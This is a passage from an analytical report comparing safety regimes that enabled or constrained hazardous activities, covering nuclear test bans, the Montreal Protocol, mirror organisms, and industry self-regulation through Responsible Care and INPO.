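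Teller's response to a suggestion Eisenhower made at the June 1957 meeting casts some doubt on the humanitarian motive. Eisenhower suggested that the United States might share the clean-bomb technology with "the other fellow", meaning the Soviet Union. In a war, cleaner Soviet bombs would have spared Americans from fallout. After leaving the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the President that sharing would not be a good idea.

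### The talks on a full ban

The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its tests in March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 monitoring stations could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. All three nuclear powers stopped all testing that autumn and did not resume for almost three years, without any inspection, while their diplomats tried to turn the halt into a treaty.

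Explosions in the air are easy to detect from far away, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. The two sides bargained for years over the annual number of visits.

| Date | American and British demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
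| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number proposed | None |

Part of the gap came from an American overcount of small Soviet earthquakes. After underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts reported that these earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva scientists had assumed. The United States demanded 20 visits so that it could inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors, and the overcount raised that number. Burr and Montford write that the analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. During that time, American officials told the Soviets that the Geneva findings were too optimistic.

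Opponents of a ban also found ways that a country could, in theory, cheat. Albert Latter, a physicist who worked with Livermore, showed that exploding a bomb in a huge cavern would muffle its tremor. A 10-kiloton test would have needed a hole of about a million cubic meters. Several officials thought nobody could dig one, but the calculation withstood scrutiny, and critics used it to argue that no full ban could be verified.

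The two sides came closest to a broad agreement in early 1960. They accepted the outline of a treaty banning every test except small underground ones, and they would suspend those while scientists worked on ways to detect them. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to settle the number of inspections at a summit in May. Two weeks before it opened, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

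The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* reports that it carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days, with a greater total yield than all earlier tests combined. The largest exceeded 50 megatons. President John F. Kennedy resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following spring.

### Whether a full ban was possible in 1963

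By early 1963 the two sides were four or five inspections apart. The National Academies found that some participants regarded five a year as the logical compromise, but neither leader seemed to feel politically secure enough to propose it. Documents released later suggest that Kennedy was more flexible. He privately authorized his chief arms control official, William Foster, to settle for five, but the Soviets would not discuss any number above three. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told colleagues that the United States faced greater risk without a test ban than with one.

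Even if the negotiators had agreed on five inspections, they would still have had to settle how to conduct them. The Soviets offered to allow three automatic earthquake detectors in their country, while the Americans asked for eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear of spying was reasonable, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the country.

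Kennedy would then have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, opposed a full ban. In April 1963 they argued that keeping the country's lead required testing "in all environments". Senators were unlikely to approve a treaty that the Chiefs testified against.

A full test ban was almost certainly out of reach by July 1963, when Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The two sides could conceivably have agreed on five inspections the previous winter, but the Senate would probably have rejected the deal. The better chance may have come before the U-2 affair, when testing had stopped and the Soviets still accepted some inspection. But even then, the treaty under negotiation would have halted small underground tests only temporarily.

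Negotiations under President Jimmy Carter show that inspection was never the only obstacle to a full test ban. By then American officials had concluded that compulsory inspections were less useful than they had thought, because a country that had cheated was unlikely to let inspectors in. The two sides largely settled the inspection issue, but the weapons laboratories still opposed a full ban, and the talks failed.

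### The 1963 treaty and the price of military support

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on August 5, 1963, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing country's borders. Exempting them removed the dispute over inspection, because each side could detect explosions everywhere else with its own instruments.

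The exception also kept the weapons programs going, which had been part of its appeal from the start. John McCone, Strauss's successor at the AEC, had proposed such an arrangement in early 1959, while his agency was pressing to resume testing. Dulles rejected it as politically impossible. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, objected that permitting any tests would leave a loophole for countries that wanted their first bomb. In July 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy that a limited treaty would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Khrushchev also refused such a treaty until the late spring of 1963.

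The Joint Chiefs made their support for the limited treaty depend on four commitments, known as *safeguards*:

1. an "aggressive" program of underground tests
2. strong weapons laboratories
3. readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere
4. better detection of other countries' tests

Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's advisers, later called this a "high price". Keeping ships, aircraft and islands ready for new atmospheric tests cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended that program in 1993. The administration accepted the safeguards, and in September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

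The safeguards show unusually clearly the connection between a safety measure and the growth of an activity. The Chiefs could probably have defeated the treaty, and they obtained a presidential promise of continued testing in return for not doing so. The laboratories might have tested just as often without that promise, but it gave them a strong claim on money and political support.

### Tests and fallout after 1963

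The treaty did not reduce the number of American and Soviet tests below the rate of the 1950s.

| Years | American tests a year | Soviet tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 24 | 10 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | 53 | 69 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964–70 | 45 | 16 |
| 1971–80 | 21 | 24 |
| 1981–90 | 15 | 15 |

From 1964 to 1970 the United States tested almost twice as often as in the 1950s. Neither it nor the Soviet Union returned to the rapid pace of 1961 and 1962, but both might have slowed down even without the 1963 treaty.

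The totals for each country depend slightly on how the counter treats tests of several bombs at once. These are the usual figures.

| Country | All tests | In the air, in space or under water | Underground | Last test above ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 215 | 815 | 1962 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 219 | 496 | 1962 |
| France | 210 | 50 | 160 | 1974 |
| Britain | 45 | 21 | 24 | 1958 |
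| China | 45 | 23 | 22 | 1980 |

The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) lists 331 American and 221 Soviet tests before the treaty and describes them all as atmospheric, but the totals above suggest that these figures include underground tests. If they cover all tests, the two countries carried out about 550 before the treaty and 1,190 after it. The underground tests were much smaller on average. Atmospheric tests by all countries released a total of about 440 megatons, and underground tests about 90.

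Fallout declined sharply. The United Nations estimates that the average person's yearly dose from the tests peaked at about 11 millirem in 1963, roughly 5 percent of the dose from natural sources, and later fell to about half a millirem. Carbon-14 in the northern hemisphere's air nearly doubled by the mid-1960s, then declined as oceans and plants absorbed it.

The treaty deserves much, but not all, of the credit for ending atmospheric testing by the superpowers. Both had already stopped by the end of 1962, and in June 1963 Kennedy promised not to be the first to resume. The treaty turned a pause that either side could have ended, as the Soviets had ended an earlier one in 1961, into a lasting commitment.

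France and China refused to sign the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere. The American government later helped France move its tests underground, with technical assistance that President Gerald Ford approved in 1975. A Chinese official told American diplomats in 1980 that China needed atmospheric tests until it could test underground. Testing underground did reduce fallout from countries determined to keep testing.

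### Leaks and the agreement not to discuss them

Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and dust through cracks in the ground, a process testers call *venting*. The treaty outlawed debris that crossed a border, but the negotiators had not discussed what counted as debris. The United States counted gases as well as particles, while the Soviet Union counted only particles.

In January 1965 American aircraft and instruments collected debris in the Far East from a Soviet test. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, who denied that any debris had left the Soviet Union. The next year a leak from an American test called Pin Stripe sent a radioactive cloud toward the Midwest. The AEC had dairy cows in Nevada temporarily taken off pasture and concluded that there was no risk to health.

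The worst American leak came on December 18, 1970, when a test called Baneberry opened a fissure 315 feet long and sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high. It exposed 86 workers to radiation, and Canada detected particles on its side of the border. The United States stopped testing for six months and improved its containment methods. The Soviets spent little on containment, and an American official counted six leaks from their tests over about a year ending in late 1971.

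Each government complained to the other in private. In February 1967 the Soviet ambassador asked the Americans to stop raising the leaks, because others might exploit them to undermine the treaty. In December 1971 the American diplomat Holsey Handyside told a British colleague that silence about the leaks was a "gentlemen's agreement" that benefited both sides. The National Security Archive thinks the silence may have been a habit rather than an explicit bargain. The American government did not acknowledge its protests until May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident.

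The leaks did far less harm to the world's population than atmospheric testing had, so the silence about them matters mainly because of the reasons for it. Handyside explained that the United States wanted the Soviet Union to contain its underground tests better, partly to limit opposition to "all nuclear testing". Officials evidently believed that fallout could revive the wider movement against tests, and that keeping it out of the news would help them continue testing.

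### A first step or a substitute

Burr and Montford call the treaty a "significant international public health success", but they also write that it aided the arms race by making underground tests "a routine event". Both judgments are sound, because the treaty was more restrictive than unlimited testing in the air but enabled underground tests that a full ban would have prohibited.

Supporters could fairly call the 1963 treaty a first step. Its preamble committed the signatories to seek an end to all tests, and in 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground explosions below 150 kilotons. The detection network that the Joint Chiefs had demanded as a safeguard also helped make a full ban easier to verify. But countries did not sign a full ban until 1996, more than thirty years later, after the United States and Russia had stopped testing.

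The National Academies concluded that because the treaty reduced public pressure for a full ban, nobody seriously tried to negotiate one for 14 years. The Soviets did propose one early in 1974, but President Richard Nixon rejected it. In 1973, a Pentagon research chief had defended testing as a way to keep trained weapons scientists, who might otherwise lose interest and leave.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the treaty. The Vietnam War drew protesters to another cause, and better relations between the superpowers made the arms race seem less urgent. Even at its strongest, public pressure had not produced a full ban, but it had helped produce the total halt of 1958 to 1961, so officials had good reason to take it seriously.

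Rejecting the limited treaty to maintain that pressure would have been a bad gamble in 1963. Without an agreement, both superpowers would probably have resumed atmospheric testing, and fallout would have killed some people while negotiators held out for a full ban they might never get. The safeguards are harder to defend on these grounds, since they committed the government to underground testing with no date for reviewing or ending it. But without them the treaty might have failed in the Senate.

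The arms race continued after the treaty. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, while the American arsenal, already close to 30,000 in 1963, peaked in 1967. Much of that growth required no new tests, because both countries could keep building proven designs. Testing mattered more for new designs, such as the compact warheads that let one missile attack several targets. McNamara expected a full test ban to slow progress toward warheads with more power for their weight, but it would not have limited production of existing designs.

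## Regimes that shrank or stopped a hazardous activity

Most of the activities examined so far grew under their safety regimes, but cases of growth alone cannot show which features of a regime cause it. By contrast, countries have almost stopped producing the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, nuclear explosions have become rare, and nobody has made a mirror organism, a microbe whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In all three cases, there are serious reasons to doubt that the regime caused this.

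### Ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and fill foam insulation. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring.

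The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, capped each country's total production and its total consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Each chemical counts toward the caps according to its *ozone depletion potential* (ODP), the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The caps limit the total, whereas a leak standard for refrigerators would have let emissions grow with the number of refrigerators. The Environmental Protection Agency divided the American total by giving each producer and importer tradable allowances based on its business in 1986.

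Governments soon tightened the limits on CFCs.

| Agreement | Required cuts in CFCs from 1986 levels, industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20% cut in 1993, 50% cut in 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut in 1995, 85% cut in 1997, phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut in 1994, phase-out by 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. The later agreements mattered more than the 1987 Montreal Protocol. According to *Twenty Questions* (2022), published by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, the 1987 terms would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the stratosphere, and projections showed a lasting decline only after the 1992 Copenhagen amendment.

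The treaty made its controls easier to tighten. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as published by the UN's Ozone Secretariat, requires members to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, after scientific and technical panels report to them. Members can then speed up the cuts in chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without a new ratification.

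Trade rules put pressure on countries that stayed out. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-members from January 1990, and later amendments extended the ban to other groups. Members also set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the change. China and India had not signed in 1987 and expected to make many more refrigerators, but both joined within two years of the fund's creation. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million in unspent money carried over.

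World consumption of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million ODP tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, the treaty has led to the phase-out of about 1.8 million ODP tonnes, or 99 percent, of all the chemicals it covers. At Kigali, the Secretariat's head put the figure at 99.5 percent.

The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs last for decades. The last full assessment, published in 2022 and summarized in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, found that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh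 largest since 1979, but scientists attribute this mainly to unusually strong polar winds, and ozone concentrations stayed above those of the worst years of the early 2000s.

#### Leaks in the limit

Some producers have broken the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although reported production was close to zero. Researchers using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that ten years of such production would have delayed the ozone hole's disappearance by a few years. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) warned in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that unexpected emissions of several controlled chemicals were undermining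 the treaty's success. At Kigali, members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

A legal exemption may do more damage. The Montreal Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical loss at 3.6 percent, about seven times as much, and finds that production for this use has been rising. It projects that if nobody acts, ozone at middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would.

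#### Whether substitutes would have ended CFCs anyway

The best argument against crediting the treaty is that CFCs were already becoming replaceable. The United States had banned most aerosol uses in 1978. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the early cuts were consistent with countries acting in their own interest, so the treaty may largely have recorded cuts they were willing to make anyway. The Ozone Secretariat itself credits industry's substitutes as well as compliance with the treaty.

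But developing the substitutes depended partly on the prospect of regulation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its research around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely, and stepped it up again in 1986 as negotiations advanced. Most alternatives cost more, so customers had little reason to switch while CFCs remained cheap and legal. Self-interest also explains the early cuts in rich countries better than it explains why China and India gave up a cheap chemical they had planned to use more of.

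The treaty was therefore very likely a constraining regime, and it was much easier to accept because the same companies could sell replacements. Many of those replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed to cut them too, by more than 80 percent over about thirty years.

The harm the treaty prevented is harder to estimate, because any figure depends on what would have happened to production without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the treaty to prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The Ozone Secretariat's estimate of the warming avoided by mid-century assumes growth of 3 to 3.5 percent a year, which would have doubled emissions every 20 to 23 years.

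### The halt in nuclear explosions

The 1963 treaty left underground nuclear tests legal, and national decisions ended most of them. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and declared a halt a year later. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt, allowed no more than 15 tests after it, and banned testing from late 1996 unless another country tested. President Bill Clinton extended the halt, and the United States carried out none of the 15 permitted tests. Britain also had to stop because it tested in Nevada. France and China each completed a final series in 1996.

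The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

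Even so, the number of nuclear tests fell sharply. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain and China carried out 2,045 tests between 1945 and 1996, about forty a year. In the thirty years since, governments have announced ten: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998, counting simultaneous explosions as one test, and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

#### Monitoring and simulation

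The treaty organization in Vienna already runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which pick up ground tremors, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. The organization can report a suspicious event but cannot send inspectors to the site until the treaty is in force.

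The main gap in detection is very small explosions and those muffled in a cavern, as in Albert Latter's calculation. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, which is responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China is conducting such tests. In February 2026, an American official had accused China of a secret test in June 2020, and China denied the accusation.

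The weapons laboratories could accept a halt to testing more easily because they received a large program to maintain warheads without exploding them. Clinton made American support for a complete ban conditional on this program in 1995. Its scientists use supercomputers, powerful lasers, data from old tests and *subcritical* experiments, which compress plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The program funded the laboratories to work without tests, whereas the Joint Chiefs' safeguards of 1963 had guaranteed them more underground ones. Because the laboratories could still maintain the arsenal, the halt constrained testing much more than it constrained nuclear weapons.

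#### The halt since October 2025

On October 30, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, and some people thought he was referring to missiles. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it constantly does so without exploding them. A few days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were not nuclear explosions.

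Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, thought that a return to full nuclear tests would backfire, since other countries would follow and could catch up with American knowledge. That gives the United States a selfish reason to keep the halt, because it has carried out more tests than all other countries combined.

Nearly a year after Trump's announcement, the Nevada experiment still used only chemical explosives. North Korea's September 2017 test is the last nuclear explosion any government has announced. But if the allegation about China is correct, at least one country has not fully observed the halt.

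#### Whether the treaty mattered

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons before the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused them to stop. The Cold War was ending, new warheads seemed less urgent, and both countries had decades of test data. India and Pakistan stopped testing after 1998 without signing the treaty. Russia has announced no test since withdrawing its ratification.

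The evidence that the treaty had an effect is better for France and China. Both negotiated it while finishing their tests, and then signed. France had called its final series necessary for moving to simulation, so the prospect of a ban probably gave both countries a deadline. But they may also have learned most of what they wanted to know by then. The treaty's monitoring network has since made it hard to test a bomb of ordinary size unnoticed, and a country that resumes testing can expect others to follow. National halts probably ended most testing, while the treaty made it politically harder to start again.

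### Mirror organisms

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living cells build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They argued that immune systems, which recognize molecules largely by shape, might fail to stop such bacteria from infecting people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control them. They thought making one would take at least ten years. They recommended that nobody do so unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. They did not ask to halt research on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

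This demand was stricter than the one at Asilomar, where scientists agreed on conditions for resuming their experiments. Containment levels would be poor protection against this danger, because a single escape could cause a catastrophe if the scientists warning of it are right.

Discussion of mirror organisms widened in 2025. Scientists took up the subject in February at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, then at conferences in Paris in June and Manchester in September, and organizers planned another in Singapore for 2026. They disagreed, among other things, about how early to stop, with some wanting to rule out certain steps toward a mirror cell and others fearing that this would block useful chemistry. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror organisms.

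The first major government restriction came in July 2026, when a footnote in the U.S. Government policy on dangerous gain-of-function research added the creation of mirror organisms to the work barred from federal funding. The policy's test of serious harm to society also applies to mirror organisms, so a researcher could in principle argue that a particular one would be harmless, but a reviewer would be unlikely to accept that given the scientists' warning.

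The policy less clearly covers early steps toward a mirror cell. It does not define a mirror organism, and an experiment many years from producing a living cell might not count even as *potential* dangerous research. The policy also permits purely computational research in most cases, even if it includes designing new biological agents. Funding agencies enforce the policy only by withholding or revoking federal money.

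The ban on mirror bacteria did not require anyone to give up a product or close a factory. No company sold the bacteria, no patients depended on them, and chemists can make mirror-image drugs without a living mirror cell. Opponents would therefore have had to argue that an uncertain future benefit justified risking a catastrophe. By contrast, companies had sold CFCs for decades before they were restricted, and Stanford had applied for a patent on gene splicing three months before the Asilomar conference.

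It is very hard to credit the regime with stopping anything, because no mirror organisms existed before or after the warning, and by the scientists' own estimate nobody could have made one by 2026. The warning did change some research plans. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had worked toward a mirror cell, abandoned that goal and signed the warning. But a few changed plans don't show whether the restraint will last once a laboratory can make a mirror organism or a company expects to profit from one.

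## Features that separate enabling regimes from constraining ones

The ozone treaty and the machine test for cigarette tar each gave officials a number to track. CFC production almost ended under the treaty, while tar readings fell for decades without any demonstrated benefit to smokers. The two regimes differed in many ways, so this section considers separately the nine differences that recur across the cases. Each could plausibly affect how much of an activity takes place.

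### Nine features and how each might work

Aggregate limits, including bans (which set the limit at zero), directly restrict the total amount of an activity, while per-unit standards do not.

A stop rule should matter more if outsiders can detect the triggering condition themselves, because otherwise the rule relies on the operator to report a fact that will shut down its own work.

A body that sets the rules for an activity also promotes it if the body's budget or legal mission depends on the activity growing. Every refusal then works against that budget or mission, as it did at the Atomic Energy Commission.

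A measure tracks the harm if halving the measured quantity roughly halves the harm. If it does not, as with cigarette tar readings, people can come to accept a product because its reading fell, even though it is as dangerous as before.

The first safety rules for a technology are partly guesswork, so a regime's effect depends heavily on whether later revisions loosen or tighten them. Operators follow every revision closely because their income depends on it, while the public usually loses interest. Rules are therefore likely to loosen over time unless the regime has something like the Montreal Protocol's compulsory reviews.

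The burden of proof determines whether an activity can proceed while its safety is uncertain. Proponents who bear the burden must show that the activity is safe enough before it can proceed. If critics bear it, the activity continues until they show harm, which can take decades when a disease develops slowly.

Penalties give people a reason not to break a rule. Coverage is the share of possible actors that the rule binds, and work can move to anyone left out. A substitute gives users another way to get what they want at a tolerable cost, so a limit hurts fewer people and fewer oppose it.

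These features affect different parts of total harm. Aggregate limits, the burden of proof and substitutes mainly affect the number of units, while penalties and good measures mainly ensure that each unit meets its standard. A strictly enforced regime may therefore permit a great deal of growth, as aviation's did.

### The cases side by side

In the table, every "yes" should favor constraint, and a question mark means the entry is doubtful. "More" and "less" give each regime's probable effect on the amount of the activity, compared with the realistic alternative at the time.

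| Regime | Effect | Total limited | Stop rule outsiders can check | Rule-setter does not promote | Measure tracks harm | Revisions tighten | Burden on proponents | Penalties | All actors covered | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | More | No | No | No | Yes? | No | Part | Yes | No | No |
| High-containment laboratories | More? | No | No | No | Yes? | Yes? | No | Yes | No | No |
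| Gain-of-function, 2017 | More? | No | No | No | No? | Yes? | Part | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Nuclear power to 1971 | More | No | No | No | No? | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-tar cigarettes | More? | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No? | Yes | No |
| Underground tests after 1963 | More | No | No? | No | Yes? | Part | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear power after 1971 | Less? | No | Part | Yes, from 1975 | Part? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
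| Gain-of-function since 2025 | Less | Part | Part | No | Part? | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Less | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear tests since 1992 | Less | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mirror organisms | Less? | Yes | No | No? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Part | No | Yes |

Aggregate limits separate the groups best. None of the six enabling regimes had one. Three of the five constraining regimes did, and the 2025–26 restrictions on gain-of-function research had one for the banned class. Part of this pattern is nearly true by definition, because a ban that people obey can only reduce an activity.

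The burden of proof is more informative, because a regime can place it on a technology's proponents and still approve everything they propose. Proponents bore it at least partly in all five constraining regimes, but clearly bore it in none of the enabling ones. The nearest exception is early nuclear power, where a company had to apply for a license, but the AEC wanted to grant it. The availability of substitutes also correlates well with constraint, though coal was available throughout the reactor boom.

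Penalties do not distinguish enabling regimes from constraining ones. NIH could cut off a university's funds and the AEC could refuse a license, yet recombinant DNA research and nuclear power both grew. No international court punishes countries for testing nuclear weapons, yet testing has almost stopped. Coverage does not distinguish them either, because gaps weakened both the recombinant DNA guidelines, which were enabling, and the 2026 ban on funding dangerous pathogen research, which was meant to constrain.

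Whether the rule-setter promotes the activity matters less than the AEC's history suggests. Five of the six enabling regimes were run by promoters of the activity, but so were several constraining ones. One of the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria, for example, had been trying to make a mirror cell. The Federal Trade Commission had no stake in selling cigarettes, yet it lent its name to a misleading test.

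### The same technology under two regimes

Comparing one technology before and after a change of rules holds the hazard constant, which the table cannot do. Gisselquist's *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* notes that researchers widely use such pairs but have little clear guidance on choosing them. The main risk in this comparison is that demand may have changed along with the rules.

Nuclear testing shows the largest break. The United States carried out about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970 and none since 1992. The bombs and laboratories were much the same. Three features had changed: Congress limited the number of tests and then banned them, anyone who wanted to resume testing had to justify it, and the laboratories received money for simulation. But the Cold War had also ended, so the government wanted fewer new warheads.

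In pathogen research, the demand for experiments probably changed much less. NIH sent four projects to department-level review in more than seven years under the 2017 framework, whereas the 2025 suspension paused 40. NIH was the main funder in both periods, so having a promoter in charge cannot explain the difference. By 2025 the rule covered more research, and work stopped until somebody cleared it. Many of the paused projects were on tuberculosis, which suggests that a strong constraint can still be poorly targeted.

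Nuclear power provides a weaker comparison. Rules tightened and construction costs rose after the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, but reactor orders peaked after the ruling and collapsed only when electricity demand slowed.

The rules for cigarettes changed what companies could say but didn't limit how much they could sell. In 2006, a judge first banned words such as "light". The share of American adults who smoked fell by about 0.5 percentage points a year from 1980 to 2006, and by about 0.6 points a year from then to 2023. The later fall was faster as a proportion of remaining smokers, but higher taxes and e-cigarettes could explain that. Banning a misleading claim was worthwhile, but it had no clear effect on the amount of smoking.

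### Responsible Care and INPO

Two American industries started to police themselves after a disaster, and researchers have studied the results closely. The comparison is useful because the two programs differed mainly in their compliance checks and penalties.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required its members to adopt it. Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes, observes that these codes have emerged in industries that citizens and government distrust or think unsafe.

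The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, and each company assessed its own progress. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, reported that the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, possibly because the program turned public attention toward them.

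A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to get help, which would make the program look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for this by predicting membership partly from the circumstances of a company's other plants. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and still found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several tests, membership raised a plant's weighted air pollution, relative to its size, by 7 to 9 percent, which is more than the industry's average yearly reduction.

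These results fit the theory well. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three difficulties: poor performers join to shield themselves from scrutiny, members promise effort that nobody can observe, and nonmembers benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study of Responsible Care, had already identified such collective action problems.

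Responsible Care did reassure investors. Before it began, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others in related businesses. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports King's finding that these losses became much smaller after the program started. Investors, who can deny a company money, became less worried about an industry whose members had not improved any faster than other companies. This is unusually direct evidence that a safety program can legitimize an activity without making it safer. However, investors may not have believed the industry had become safer, since they could have expected the program to head off costly regulation.

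The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) started in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams of about 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, spend two weeks at each plant roughly every two years. They grade the plant from 1 to 5, and the heads of all the utilities hear one another's grades in a private meeting. The industry's insurer charges less for plants with good grades. INPO also warns the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems. In the 1980s, its complaints about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty, contributed to the NRC's shutdown of the plant and the removal of several executives.

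*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) attributes much of INPO's strength to the industry's fear of a shared disaster. Other fuels can replace nuclear power, so one bad accident could close every reactor. As one utility's chief executive put it, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Banks lack this incentive because governments regard finance as essential.

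American reactors ran at less than half their potential output in the early 1970s and at almost 91 percent in 2010. INPO was only one cause of the increase, but safer operation and higher output went together because a plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more power. INPO never limited the number of reactors and probably helped the existing ones stay open, which would make it a good enabling regime.

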